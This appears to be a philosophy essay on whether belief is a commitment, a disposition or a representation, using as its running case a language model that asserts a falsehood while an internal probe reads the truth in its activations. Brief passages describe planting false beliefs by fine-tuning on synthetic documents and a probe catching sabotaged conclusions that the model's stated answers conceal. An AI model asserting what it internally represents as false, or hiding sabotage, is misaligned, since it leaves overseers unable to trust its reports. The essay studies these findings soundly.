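# Belief as commitment, and whether a language model believes what it asserts

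## When a model says one thing and encodes another

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out, this includes everyday beliefs, such as the belief that one has a head, as well as considered convictions. Philosophers disagree about what this involves. Some think believing is having a stored inner state, some think it is a pattern in what a person does, and others think it is committing oneself to a claim and having to answer for it. The disagreement rarely shows with people, because someone who has stored the information that it is raining will usually also carry an umbrella and stand by the claim. It shows more with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can compare a model's answers with the information encoded inside it, and the two sometimes conflict.

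### The running case

Suppose someone asks a language model whether Sting is a police officer, and the model answers "yes". (Sting is a musician who used to sing in a band called the Police.) A much smaller program that reads the model's internal state classifies the claim as false. What does the model believe about the claim?

The example comes from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), which studied models that are now very old. In the paper's illustration, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the small program estimates a 0.9 probability that "yes" is wrong.

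*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how such a model works. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, and each token's list can take in information from the tokens before it. From the last token's final list, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. It chooses one using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to write its answer. The lists inside the layers are the model's activations. They change with every input, while the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the layers update the lists, stay fixed after training.

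The small program is a probe. To build one, researchers feed the model statements that they already know to be true or false, record the activation at a chosen layer for each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The usual formula is logistic regression. The probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight of its own, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of truth:

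P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. The probe's only input is the activations, so if it sorts new statements correctly, the activations must encode either their truth or something correlated with it.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Researchers can use it to produce something close to the running case. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to speak as various historical figures, using 300 questions and answers for each. A model playing Darwin should then affirm that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled their probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Although fine-tuning changed the model's answers a good deal, its representation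 of the facts hardly changed, since the scores for the figures' mistaken beliefs rose by only 0.05 and stayed below the midpoint.

What a model says and what it encodes can also agree. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if some false claim were true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. Except where a claim was blatantly absurd, their probe then mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, which matched the fine-tuned models' answers.

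A conflict can also arise without role-play. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished valid conclusions from sabotaged ones with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it would rank a random valid conclusion above a random sabotaged one 96% of the time. The model's stated answers did not reflect the difference. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result for two base models (models before fine-tuning). When the statements contained a negation, probes separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly. One model's answers made only weak use of that information, the other's ranked the statements the wrong way round, and both models answered "False" nearly every time.

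A probe can be wrong about what a model encodes. Sturgeon and colleagues grant that theirs may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether it is true, and Liu and colleagues found that the probe and the model's answer rarely disagreed with confidence on two of their three sets of questions. For the running case, we can assume that the probe is right and the model's activations carry the content that Sting is not a police officer. That leaves open whether this content affects anything else the model does.

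### Three accounts of belief

Most philosophers of mind accept some version of the representational account, on which believing p means having a representation of p that plays the role of a belief. The representation has to be available for inferences where p matters and for deliberation about how to get what one wants.

A representation can exist without being a belief, so the probe in the running case does not by itself show that the model "really" believes Sting is not a policeman. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets seem to represent a direction, but Fred Dretske, a leading defender of the representational account, denied that such bacteria have beliefs in the full sense. He held that belief requires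 many integrated representational systems that are partly acquired through learning and ready to guide behavior.

So for the representationalist, whether the model believes not-p depends on how it uses the representation, which the stipulation left open. If the representation of not-p steers the model's inferences and choices, then the model believes not-p and its "yes" misreports that belief. If the representation has no such influence, there is little reason to call it a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that a belief-like representation should meet. Philosophers who define beliefs by their causes and effects often include, among the typical effects of believing something, a tendency to assert it when conditions favor sincerity. The representation of not-p has not had that effect, which counts somewhat against calling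 it a belief. But it might still have all the other effects, and a second representation, of p, might be producing the "yes".

On dispositional accounts, to believe p is to tend to act, react and infer as though p were true, whatever the inner machinery. Robert Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to AI agents, also involves desires. It holds that someone believes p if she is inclined to act in ways that would generally get her what she wants if p and her other beliefs were true. The encyclopedia illustrates the appeal of dispositional accounts with Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. He plainly seems to believe that a field goal is worth three points, even before anyone has looked inside his head.

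Interpretationism, a closely related view, holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behavior, on the assumption that it is rational. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this idea to test models. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments) and asked for 16 different judgments or decisions on every case. From some of a model's outputs on a case, they inferred its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the most capable models' outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, but weaker models were much less predictable. Whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a model therefore depends on the model, and researchers can measure this.

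On these accounts, one "yes" about Sting is weak evidence of what the model believes. If the model also suggests him as a speaker for a police conference and infers that he must have been through a police academy, it believes p. If it answers "yes" but leaves him off every list of police officers it compiles, the evidence suggests that it believes not-p. If it does some of each, there may be no fact about which it believes. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the two best-known interpretationists, both accepted that beliefs can be indeterminate in this way. The probe's reading matters only to the extent that it helps predict such behavior.

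The remaining account treats belief as a normative commitment. Someone who believes p ought to treat p as true, accept what follows from it, and answer for failing to do so. Bilgrami (2010) gives an example in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*. If I believe there is a table in front of me, I ought also to believe that running hard into it would injure me, even if I have never thought about it.

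On Bilgrami's account, if the model can commit itself to anything, its "yes" looks like a commitment. Having given that answer, it ought to accept that Sting works for a police force, and to defend the claim or withdraw it when someone mentions his albums. The model has not committed itself to the contrary pattern in its activations, so that pattern is not a belief in this sense, however well the probe reads it. But it is a large assumption that a model can commit itself to anything. Bilgrami's account concerns human agents, as do those of Tyler Burge and Richard Moran. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* groups the three as agentialists, people who think that we know our own beliefs in a special way because we make up our minds about them as rational agents. Applying their accounts to a machine requires premises that a theory of human belief doesn't supply.

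### Assertion, avowal and the assertion view

The view of models that the commitment account suggests also depends on the distinction between reading a sentence aloud and asserting it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher who asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet. Robin says the words but doesn't put anything forward as true.

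The original story can be extended a little. At lunch the caretaker asks Robin about the gate. Robin left it open and doesn't want trouble, so she lies by asserting that it's closed. Later a friend asks what she actually thinks. Robin thinks about the gate and makes an avowal by replying, "I believe it's open."

An assertion is a speech act that puts a proposition forward as true. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, argues that the speaker commits to the proposition by explicitly presenting it as true, and a liar can do that too. An avowal is a sincere first-person statement of belief that expresses the speaker's own stand on the question, so it can't be a lie. It also differs from a report based on watching oneself. If Robin had noticed that she kept glancing nervously at the gate and concluded, "I suppose I must believe it's open," she would have been describing herself much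 as her friend might have described her.

The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that anyone who asserts something implies that she believes it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves may be true. But a speaker can imply a belief she doesn't have, as Robin did with the caretaker, so any sensible claim that models believe what they assert must be limited to sincere assertions.

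In ordinary use, to assert something sincerely is to assert what one believes, so it is trivially true that a model believes what it sincerely asserts. To give the claim content, we need to define "sincere" without mentioning belief. One workable definition is that the model is answering a straight question in its own voice, without playing a part or quoting someone, and that neither its instructions nor its training is meant to deceive the person asking. The Darwin models don't meet this condition, so their denials of modern physics aren't sincere in this sense, and the conflict between those denials and a probe's results is less puzzling than it first looks. We assume that the model in the running case does meet the condition.

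The model's "yes" is about Sting and doesn't mention the model, so in form it is an assertion rather than a statement of belief. But a plain statement of fact can also avow a belief if it expresses the speaker's stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* notes that if I answer a question about what I believe by saying "There are black swans," I represent myself as believing it, just as I would by adding "I believe that". Whether a model has a stand to express is a separate question.

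The assertion view makes two claims about the running case:

1. The sincere answer is the belief. The model answered "yes" to the question whether p, so it believes p.
2. The contrary representation is not a belief. The model carries the content that not-p as mere information, which it may even use, but it does not believe not-p.

Claim (2) doesn't follow from (1), though people who find (1) attractive tend to infer it, as though a model could have only one belief about Sting. Believing p is compatible with also believing not-p, and people often hold inconsistent beliefs, particularly when they haven't noticed one of them. Bilgrami relies on this when he describes a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine, while everyone around her can see that she is anxious about it. He holds that she does believe her health is fine, but that she also has a second belief, which she is unaware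 of, that she is or might be sick. Applied to the Sting case, his treatment would accept (1) and reject (2), because the model would believe both that Sting is a police officer and that he isn't.

(2) does not support (1) either. Even if the representation of not-p is completely idle, the model might still say "yes" without believing it.

A defender of the assertion view needs another premise to get from (1) to (2). "Nothing can believe both p and not-p" would be enough, but people can believe both, and the defender would have to argue that models can't. "Only commitments are beliefs" would also be enough, provided that the representation isn't itself a commitment. That premise is much stronger than the claim that some beliefs are commitments. It also goes further than Bilgrami, who thinks that the word "belief" is ambiguous and can apply to dispositions too.

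## What it means for a belief to be a commitment

Bilgrami thinks the word "belief" can apply to both commitments and dispositions. If so, it should be possible to have one without the other. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat with a kitchen clock that runs ten minutes fast. Ana found this out by checking the clock against her phone, and she warns visitors about it. Yet most mornings she glances up, sees 8:20, panics and runs for the 8:25 bus. When Ben reminds her that she had fifteen minutes, she says she knows, and that running was silly. Ben set the clock himself and insists that it is right. But over the months he has slipped, without noticing, into leaving the flat ten minutes later than he should by that clock, and he always catches his bus. If Ana pointed this out, he would say he had been lucky and ought to leave earlier.

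Ana is committed to the proposition that the clock is fast, but in the mornings she is not disposed to act on it. Ben is disposed to act on it but is not committed to it. They differ in what they count as a mistake. Ana thinks she was wrong to run, while Ben would think he had been wrong to dawdle.

The example is slightly too simple, because Ana has many other dispositions that fit her commitment. She warns visitors, for instance, and would be surprised if the clock agreed with her phone. So the example shows only that a commitment differs from one way of acting, and a commitment might still be some larger set of dispositions. Bilgrami argues that it couldn't be, but his argument depends on what sort of thing a commitment is, which philosophers disagree about.

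### What binds the believer

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats commitment as a social status. On Brandom's view, there would be no commitments if nobody treated anybody as committed. He describes people in conversation as keeping score on one another, tracking what each speaker is committed to and entitled to. When Ana tells the plumber that the clock is fast, she undertakes a commitment. He may now attribute it to her, ask for her reasons, and repeat the claim on her authority.

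Entitlement is a separate status from commitment. Ana is entitled to her claim because she checked the clock. If she had made the claim up to excuse being early, she would be just as committed to it but not entitled to it. Brandom uses the two statuses to explain how claims conflict. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. People can still be committed to both, but then they have to give something up.

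A speaker can also have commitments she hasn't noticed. Suppose Ana has said that her kitchen clock runs ten minutes fast, and wrote in her diary that the plumber arrived at three by that clock. He bills her from 2:50, and she complains that he is charging for time before he came. He can answer that, by her own account, he came at 2:50. Ana never put the two facts together, but for Brandom she was committed to the conclusion all along. This is why he is wary of the word "belief", which can mean only what people would acknowledge, or everything that follows from what they have acknowledged. He prefers the term "doxastic commitment", meaning a commitment to the truth of a claim.

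Brandom modelled commitment and entitlement on obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the parallel cannot be right, and doubts that commitment is normative at all. One mismatch is that people are normally permitted to do what they are obliged to do, but are often committed to claims they aren't entitled to make. The doubt about normativity matters more for a theory of belief. A football team that is two goals down has a status under the rules, but that status alone doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. Perhaps Ana's commitments are likewise just entries on a score that other people keep. If she really ought to answer the plumber, that obligation needs an explanation.

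Bilgrami calls a belief of this kind an "internal ought" because he locates the "ought" in the believer. Given what Ana believes about the clock, she ought not to panic at 8:20. She fails to live up to this most mornings, but she still has the commitment, because a norm is by nature something people can fall short of. To have the commitment, she must be ready to accept criticism when she notices the failure and to try to do better, perhaps by training herself to subtract ten minutes. She can have this readiness before she notices any failure. By contrast, if Ana hardly ever did what she was supposedly disposed to do, and nothing was getting in the way, we would conclude that she didn't have the disposition.

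The requirement to try makes Bilgrami's account demanding. Someone who apologized every morning for ten years but never tried to subtract ten would meet only the easier half of his condition.

Bilgrami and Brandom also disagree about what the plumber can hold Ana to. Calvin Normore, commenting on Bilgrami's book, observed that his own commitments seem to extend to whatever they logically imply, whether or not he realizes it. Bilgrami accepts that believing one thing commits a person to others, but he doesn't count these as her commitments until she acknowledges them. His reason is that other people can justifiably hold a person to account for her commitments, with attitudes such as resentment. The plumber can correct Ana's arithmetic, but he wouldn't be justified in resenting her for every implication she had failed to work out.

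Annalisa Coliva (2018), in *Précis*, holds that a belief as commitment depends on judging that something is the case, whereas a disposition may be unconscious and need not involve any judgment. Ana judged that the clock was fast when she compared it with her phone, but Ben never made that judgment, however reliably he behaves as if the clock were fast. Coliva also agrees with Bilgrami that having a commitment involves being able to accept criticism for failing to live up to it.

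Coliva's blog post *First-Personal Self-Knowledge* adds a way to tell a commitment from a disposition. Someone can be disposed to act as if a claim is true while knowingly and willingly assenting to its negation, but nobody can be committed to the claim while doing so. If Ben noticed his habit, he could say "I believe that the clock is fast, but it isn't", and mean by the first half that he tends to act as if it were fast. This would be odd but coherent. If Ana said it to express her commitment, she would take back in the second half what she had put forward in the first, which is the absurdity that Moore noticed.

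Coliva's condition excludes many ordinary beliefs from being commitments. Ana presumably believes that the clock weighs less than the fridge, though she has never judged that it does. A defender of the condition could call this belief a disposition, or say that Ana would make a new commitment if asked. Bilgrami's condition is easier to meet, since Ana may well be ready to accept criticism for treating the clock as heavier. Under either condition, a theory of belief as commitment explains more about claims that people have considered or would stand behind than about everything else they take for granted.

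### Bilgrami's argument that beliefs are not dispositions

Donald Davidson held that beliefs are dispositions governed by the norms of rationality. Bilgrami thinks instead that beliefs, in the sense that interests him, are themselves norms. His argument has two parts. One is against people who define belief as a set of dispositions, and the other is against people who identify beliefs with dispositions on the basis of scientific discovery.

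The first part adapts G. E. Moore's argument that "good" can't be defined in terms of natural properties, the kind that the sciences study. Let D be whatever dispositions someone proposes as the definition of believing p.

1. If "believing p" meant "having D", then the question "I have D, but ought I to act that way?" would be trivial, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
2. The question isn't trivial.
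3. So "believing p" doesn't mean "having D".

Premise 2 holds. If Ben noticed that he was leaving late every morning, he could sensibly ask whether he ought to, and he would answer that he ought not.

Premise 1 is harder to defend. It isn't clear why a definition of *belief* should make a question about what one *ought* to do trivial. It would if believing p already involved being under some obligation, as Bilgrami thinks, but a philosopher who denies this can agree that the question is open and keep her definition. The natural test of a definition of belief is to ask "I have D, but do I believe p?" If D is only Ben's habit of leaving late, that question is open too, and the habit is a bad definition. But if D also includes warning visitors, subtracting ten minutes, feeling surprise when the clock and the phone agree, and everything else a believer might do or feel, it is hard to say what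 could be missing.

An open question arises for commitments too. Ana can sensibly ask, "I'm committed to the clock's being fast, but ought I to treat it as fast?", because Ben might have reset it overnight. If an open question about what one ought to do disqualified dispositions from being beliefs, it would seem to disqualify commitments as well.

Bilgrami could reply by distinguishing what Ana ought to do given what she holds from what she ought to hold. Her commitment determines the first, even if she ought to hold something else. A disposition determines neither. This difference seems real, and it is a good reason to think that a commitment isn't a first-order disposition, such as the tendency to leave late, but it doesn't show which of them is the belief.

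Moore's method also faces the old worry that a correct definition can be surprising. If a definition were wrong whenever a competent speaker found it non-trivial to ask whether it was true, philosophical analysis could never teach anyone anything.

The second part deals with identities that people discover by experience. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because nobody could have learned it from the meaning of "water" alone. Someone might say that beliefs are dispositions in the same way, and Bilgrami answers with an argument from Gottlob Frege, who held that a term has a sense (a way of presenting what it stands for) as well as a reference (the thing itself).

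1. Even if believing p is in fact having D, someone can deny it without being irrational. She merely lacks some information, like a person who has never heard that water is H2O.
2. To explain how her thoughts can be consistent, we have to say that "believing p" has a sense as well as a reference.
3. This sense expresses either a natural property or a non-natural one.
4. If the property is non-natural, then the attempt to account for belief in natural terms has failed.
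5. If the property is natural, then "believing p" has a definition in natural terms after all, and Moore's open question applies to it.

Normore doubts premise 2 because he doesn't think a name like "Cicero" needs a sense for a denial of identity to be coherent. Bilgrami replies that names need senses too. Rival explanations rely on facts such as a word's causal history, which the person denying the identity may not know, so Bilgrami thinks they can't show why her thinking is rational. His position is respectable, but it makes the second part depend on a long-contested theory of meaning.

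Thomas Baldwin, the other commentator, objects to premise 4. A sense might present a property in non-natural terms even though the property is natural. Thinking of kindness as good, for example, isn't the same as thinking of it in psychological terms, but both thoughts might pick out one property. Bilgrami answers with a principle he takes from W. V. Quine, that if we can't describe the world without a term, we should accept that the property it expresses exists. So if the normative vocabulary of belief is indispensable, there are normative properties.

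Baldwin seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. If a word is indispensable, that is a good reason to accept that it stands for something. But being unable to drop either of two descriptions doesn't settle whether the same thing fits both. Baldwin still agrees that beliefs are commitments, and bases this on the incoherence of thinking "I believe that it's raining but it isn't". The thinker attributes to herself a belief that commits her to its raining, and then repudiates that commitment. This argument doesn't require any theory of senses or non-natural properties.

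Defenders of the dispositional account can also draw on Bilgrami's own definition. Being prepared to accept criticism and try to do better looks very much like a second-order disposition, since it concerns how a person responds to her other dispositions. Bilgrami allows that commitment may involve second-order dispositions but denies that it reduces to them. He can say that the readiness gives someone the commitment, much as signing a loan agreement gives someone a debt. The debt isn't the signature, but the signature still shows who owes the money. Similarly, we can tell whether a person has a commitment by looking for the readiness, whatever a commitment ultimately is.

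That leaves the question of which state should be called "belief", which a metaphysical argument may not be able to answer. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel proposes choosing between accounts on practical grounds. He favors an account based on people's overall ways of acting and reacting, because we ought to care about these most and because the account encourages people to examine themselves. By that standard, Ana only partly believes that the clock is fast.

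The clock example has low stakes, but suppose a teacher says that all her pupils are equally able and consistently calls on the boys for the hard questions. If her sincere judgment settles what she believes, she may feel that she has nothing to examine. Bilgrami could reply that her commitment makes her behavior a failure by her own standards, which gives her good reason to examine it. Both accounts lead to criticism of the teacher. Schwitzgebel would deny that she fully believes what she says, while Bilgrami would grant the belief and fault her for not living up to it.

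### Belief and commitment as two states

One can accept everything that Brandom and Bilgrami say about being bound by a claim and still deny that believing the claim consists in being bound by it. Daniel Dennett moved toward this position by separating opinion from belief. *if you want my opinion* (2007), a guest post on the philosophy blog The Splintered Mind, explains that an opinion, for Dennett, is a reflective personal commitment to the truth of a sentence. People often form one because somebody wants an answer. Before she checked her phone, Ana might have had only a vague mistrust of the clock, until a visitor asked whether it was right and she had to stop deliberating and say something. For Dennett, this is what it means to make up one's mind. *Two Contrasts* (Dennett 1991) also contrasts belief with opinion. On his interpretationist view, beliefs are whatever best predicts what someone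 does, so an opinion is something extra that creatures with a language can have.

In *Knowledge requires commitment (instead of belief)*, Nicholas Tebben (2017) separates commitment from belief completely. He begins with commitments in general, such as those people take on when they sell a car or accept a job. Such a commitment forbids actions that would otherwise be open to a person. After selling her car, she may not drive it to Toledo, though nothing physically stops her. Taking on a commitment properly also requires standing. The seller has to own the car, and if she sells a stolen one, she has undertaken the commitment improperly.

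Committing to the truth of a claim follows the same pattern. One must act as though the claim is true and must not act as though it is false. Evidence gives one the standing to make this commitment. According to Tebben, this is because treating a claim as true includes telling it to others, and asserting things without evidence is uncooperative, which tends to make others uncooperative in return.

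Commitments must also be voluntary, which is why marriage vows made at gunpoint don't bind anyone. Belief is different. In *Belief isn't voluntary, but commitment is*, Tebben (2018) gives the example of seeing snow fall outside his window. The sight causes him to believe that it is snowing, whether or not he chooses to. It also gives him standing to commit himself to that claim, but doesn't commit him to it. An obviously sound argument likewise compels belief, but gives a reason for commitment that the person can act on or not. Tebben uses this distinction to defend the idea that people have duties in their thinking. Critics object that nobody can have a duty to believe something if belief isn't voluntary, and he answers that the duties apply to commitments.

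Commitment also differs from acceptance, which L. Jonathan Cohen defined as a policy of using a claim as a premise, whether or not one feels it to be true. A lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent. Tebben classes acceptance with belief, because both are psychological states that researchers posit to predict and explain behavior. He thinks commitments explain behavior differently, because they don't cause it. When a chess player moves his king because he is in check, the cause is his belief that he is in check, not the check itself. Bilgrami disagrees, and is willing to say that someone's commitment caused her to act.

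Tebben's main argument for the separation starts from the eliminative materialists' prediction that neuroscience will replace psychology and that beliefs will turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. This is an empirical hypothesis, and successful scientific inquiry produces knowledge, so it should be possible to know that there are no beliefs. Nobody could know this if knowing required believing. Knowing must therefore involve endorsing a claim in some other way, which Tebben suggests is commitment.

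The weak point is the step from "this is an empirical hypothesis" to "someone could know it". "There are no inquirers left in the universe" is an empirical hypothesis, and it may one day be true, but nobody could know it then. Tebben would say that no inquiry could establish it. A defender of the traditional view can say the same about the hypothesis that there are no beliefs, if she thinks that finishing an inquiry means believing something. Tebben replies that an inquiry ends in an answer the inquirer is then bound to treat as settled, and that this is a commitment. He may be right, but the inquirer might still have to form a belief as well.

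The case for two states doesn't depend on eliminative materialism, however. Suppose a hypnotist convinces Ana that the clock is fast. She learns that hypnosis is the only reason she believes this, but she still can't stop believing it. She might refuse to warn visitors or to rely on the claim in any way. It is natural to say that she believes the claim but declines to commit to it. Commitment without belief also seems possible. Someone might check every line of a proof in probability theory, stake money on the result and defend it to her friends, even though it still seems false to her.

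Philosophers still disagree about whether belief is involuntary. Hieronymi (2009) writes in *Believing at Will* that perhaps most philosophers have thought we can't believe at will, and that many of them regard this as a deep fact about belief, not just a limit of human psychology. Others think people can sometimes choose what to believe, for example when the evidence is ambiguous (*Doxastic Voluntarism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

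In *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, Keshav Singh rejects the split on different grounds, arguing that forming a belief is already a voluntary activity in a broad sense. On this account, to believe p is to represent p as true and thereby to hold that representation to a standard on which it is correct only if p is true. This is meant to explain why belief differs from imagining or assuming, which don't have to fit the evidence in the same way. The account doesn't imply that people can believe things for money, because a representation held to some other standard, such as usefulness, wouldn't be a belief.

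Singh and Tebben partly mean different things by "commitment". The hypnotized Ana would admit that her conviction was mistaken if the clock turned out to be right, so she holds it to a standard of truth and may count as committed in Singh's sense. But she isn't committed in Tebben's sense, because she hasn't bound herself to reason and act as though the clock is fast. Tebben's sense is the one that matters for a model's answers, since it concerns what someone has to stand by after giving an answer.

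If Tebben is right, the model that says Sting is a police officer might be committed to that claim without believing it. The commitment would determine what the model has to defend or withdraw. Its beliefs would depend on which states best explain its behavior, and the contrary representation could be one of those states. On Singh's account, too, giving the answer would not be enough, because the model would also have to represent the claim as true.

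Tebben thinks that people are typically committed to all and only the claims they believe, because the evidence that causes a belief usually also gives grounds for the matching commitment. This makes it reasonable to take Ana's word for what she believes about the clock. To trust a model in the same way, we would need some reason to think that whatever leads it to answer "yes" also produces the belief. In the running case, the probe's result is a reason to doubt that this is so.

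## Why a sincere avowal might settle what someone believes

If beliefs and commitments usually match, as Tebben thinks, people's statements of belief will usually be right. Other philosophers think the connection is closer, and some think a sincere avowal can't be wrong. Much of the discussion starts from a remark by Gareth Evans about how people answer questions about their own beliefs.

### Answering by looking at the world

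Evans's example was the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" If a pollster asks Nadia this, she will think about armies, alliances and leaders, just as she would if asked whether there will be a third world war. She won't search her mind for a belief about wars or review her own recent behavior. To say what her brother thinks, she would have to think about him, perhaps recalling that he has started to stockpile tinned food.

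Philosophers call this feature of questions about one's own beliefs transparency, because Nadia looks through the question about herself to a question about the world. (Bilgrami uses the word for something else, namely that people know their own beliefs.)

It is odd that this works, because the two questions are about different things. A war could come without Nadia expecting it, or she could expect one that never comes. In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) says that any rational believer knows the questions differ, and that failing to see this would be a form of solipsism.

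Moran explains this by distinguishing two ways to understand the question "What do I believe about this?" The question is theoretical if Nadia wants to discover a belief she already has, much as she would discover her brother's. If she wants to make up her mind instead, the question is deliberative, and all that matters is whether there will be a war. Once she has answered the deliberative question, she doesn't have to do anything more to believe the answer. If she had been working out what her brother ought to think, she would still have to persuade him.

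So for Moran, transparency is a standard that people can fail to meet. They meet it when they treat a belief as theirs to keep or give up in light of reasons.

### Avowing a belief and attributing it to oneself

Moran's main example of such a failure is a patient in psychoanalysis. Her analyst concludes that she feels betrayed by someone, and she comes to agree because this explains so much of what she says and does. But when she thinks about the person himself and asks whether he betrayed her, she concludes that he didn't, or she can't tell. She will say "I believe that he betrayed me" but not "He betrayed me".

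The patient attributes the belief to herself without avowing it. Her statement commits her to a claim about her own psychology, which she could defend by citing her dreams or her behavior. If she avowed the belief, she would commit herself to the claim that he betrayed her, which she would have to defend by citing what he did.

Better evidence about herself wouldn't close this gap. Moran imagines someone with a kind of telepathy about her own mind, who knows all her beliefs instantly and without error. If the patient had this ability, she would be certain that she believed he had betrayed her, but she would still have no view to offer on whether he had. If someone showed her proof of his loyalty, she could reply that it had no bearing on the psychological question of what she believes. Moran thinks successful treatment would instead let her answer that question by thinking about him.

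According to Moran, an avowal both expresses the speaker's view of the world and reports that she holds it. Similarly, someone who shouts "The brakes don't work" both states a fact and expresses a belief. Moran rejects the view that "I believe it's raining" is only a cautious way of saying that it's raining, because it would mean that Nadia could discuss everybody's beliefs except her own. On that view, her avowals couldn't be wrong about what she believes, but only because they wouldn't be about her beliefs.

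If an avowal reports something, it can presumably be false. Suppose the patient avows that he never betrayed her. The analyst still has evidence that she believes otherwise, and Moran doesn't think her avowal automatically outweighs it. The philosopher Georges Rey proposes that the beliefs people avow and the beliefs that explain their behavior are different kinds of state, just as "jade" covers two different minerals. Moran objects that the patient could then have one of each without being in conflict, and she clearly is in conflict. He concludes that "belief" means the same thing in both cases. People don't consult psychological evidence when they avow a belief, but that evidence can still count against what they avow. If Nadia's friends know that she changes her mind about the war every week, they can fairly ask her to take that into account before she announces what she believes.

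This is a real disagreement with Bilgrami, who thinks that "belief" is ambiguous between commitments and dispositions. I think Bilgrami can answer the objection, though, because things of different kinds can conflict when one is a standard and the other falls short of it. A promise to be home by six conflicts with staying at the office until eight. Similarly, the patient's disposition to act betrayed would conflict with her commitment to his innocence.

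*Responsibility for Believing* (Hieronymi 2008) gives a simple account of why making up one's mind results in a belief. On this account, to believe p is to have settled for oneself, positively, the question of whether p. The point is that we can always ask a believer "Why do you believe that?" and expect her reasons, if she has any, not that settling is an extra mental event. "No particular reason" is an acceptable reply, just as "None" is an acceptable reply to "How much money do you have in your pocket?" The question about belief fails to apply only if she hasn't settled whether p, just as the pocket question fails to apply only if the person has no pocket.

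If this is right, Nadia can't conclude that there will be a war and still wonder whether she believes it. But someone could say "yes" to a pollster without having settled the question. And the patient may have settled more than the question she avows an answer to, since Hieronymi doesn't think someone must consciously consider a question to settle it.

### Bilgrami's argument from sincerity

Bilgrami makes a stronger claim, which he calls authority:

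(A) If someone believes that she believes p, then she believes p.

He restricts (A) to beliefs that are commitments. People have no such authority over their dispositions. Ben, for example, did not notice that he was leaving the flat late every morning.

(A) looks false at first because people often seem to be wrong about what they believe. Bilgrami defends it by appealing to his requirement that anyone with a commitment be ready to accept criticism and try to do better.

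1. A sincere avowal expresses a belief about what one believes. An insincere avowal expresses no such belief.
2. Nothing could establish that someone's avowal of p is sincere unless it also established that she has the readiness just described, with respect to p.
3. Anyone who has that readiness is committed to p.
4. So anyone who sincerely avows a belief that p is committed to p.
5. Beliefs about one's own beliefs stand or fall with sincere avowals.
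6. So anyone who believes that she believes p is committed to p, which is what (A) says.

Suppose Nadia tells the pollster that a world war is coming, and the next month she buys a flat beside a naval base. A friend points out that this is strange. If Nadia says "You're right, I should have thought of that" and starts looking for somewhere else, she has the readiness, and buying the flat was only a failure to live up to her commitment. If she never sees what the flat has to do with the war, Bilgrami would doubt that she was sincere with the pollster. In neither case has she sincerely avowed a belief that she doesn't have.

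Thomas Baldwin, in his comments on Bilgrami's book, reads him as saying that avowals bring commitments about. On this reading an avowal resembles what J. L. Austin called a performative, an utterance that does what it mentions, as when saying "I promise" makes a promise. Baldwin's reason is that constitution runs in only one direction. If beliefs and avowals depend on each other, we still need to know which constitutes the other, and he thinks that for Bilgrami the avowal is basic.

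The argument from sincerity, however, requires only that Nadia couldn't have avowed the belief sincerely without being ready. Her readiness is what makes her committed, and she might have been ready long before the pollster arrived.

### Coliva's narrower claim

Coliva thinks that only some avowals can create commitments. Someone can become committed to p by judging that p, or by judging "I believe that p" as the conclusion of her deliberation. In the second case, she had no earlier commitment to discover, and her judgment about herself makes itself true. Gertler's *Agency and self-knowledge* quotes a passage in which Coliva compares such a judgment to promising someone an ice cream.

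Coliva explains how sincerely saying "I believe that p" can bring the belief into existence. Children learn to say it as a replacement for "p", and once they have, saying it is another way of undertaking the same commitment. Its effect would be mysterious if it were an ordinary description, since describing a thing doesn't usually bring it into existence. The speaker must also be rational and have the concept of belief. If she regularly ascribed beliefs to herself and then behaved as though she had never spoken, Coliva thinks her statements would lose their significance, and perhaps their meaning.

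Coliva's claim doesn't cover sensations, since nobody can give herself a headache by announcing that she has one. It also doesn't cover dispositions or past commitments. Coliva accepts that people don't strictly *know* the commitments they create in this way, though other philosophers might resist that consequence. For Coliva, calling it knowledge only means that there is no room for error.

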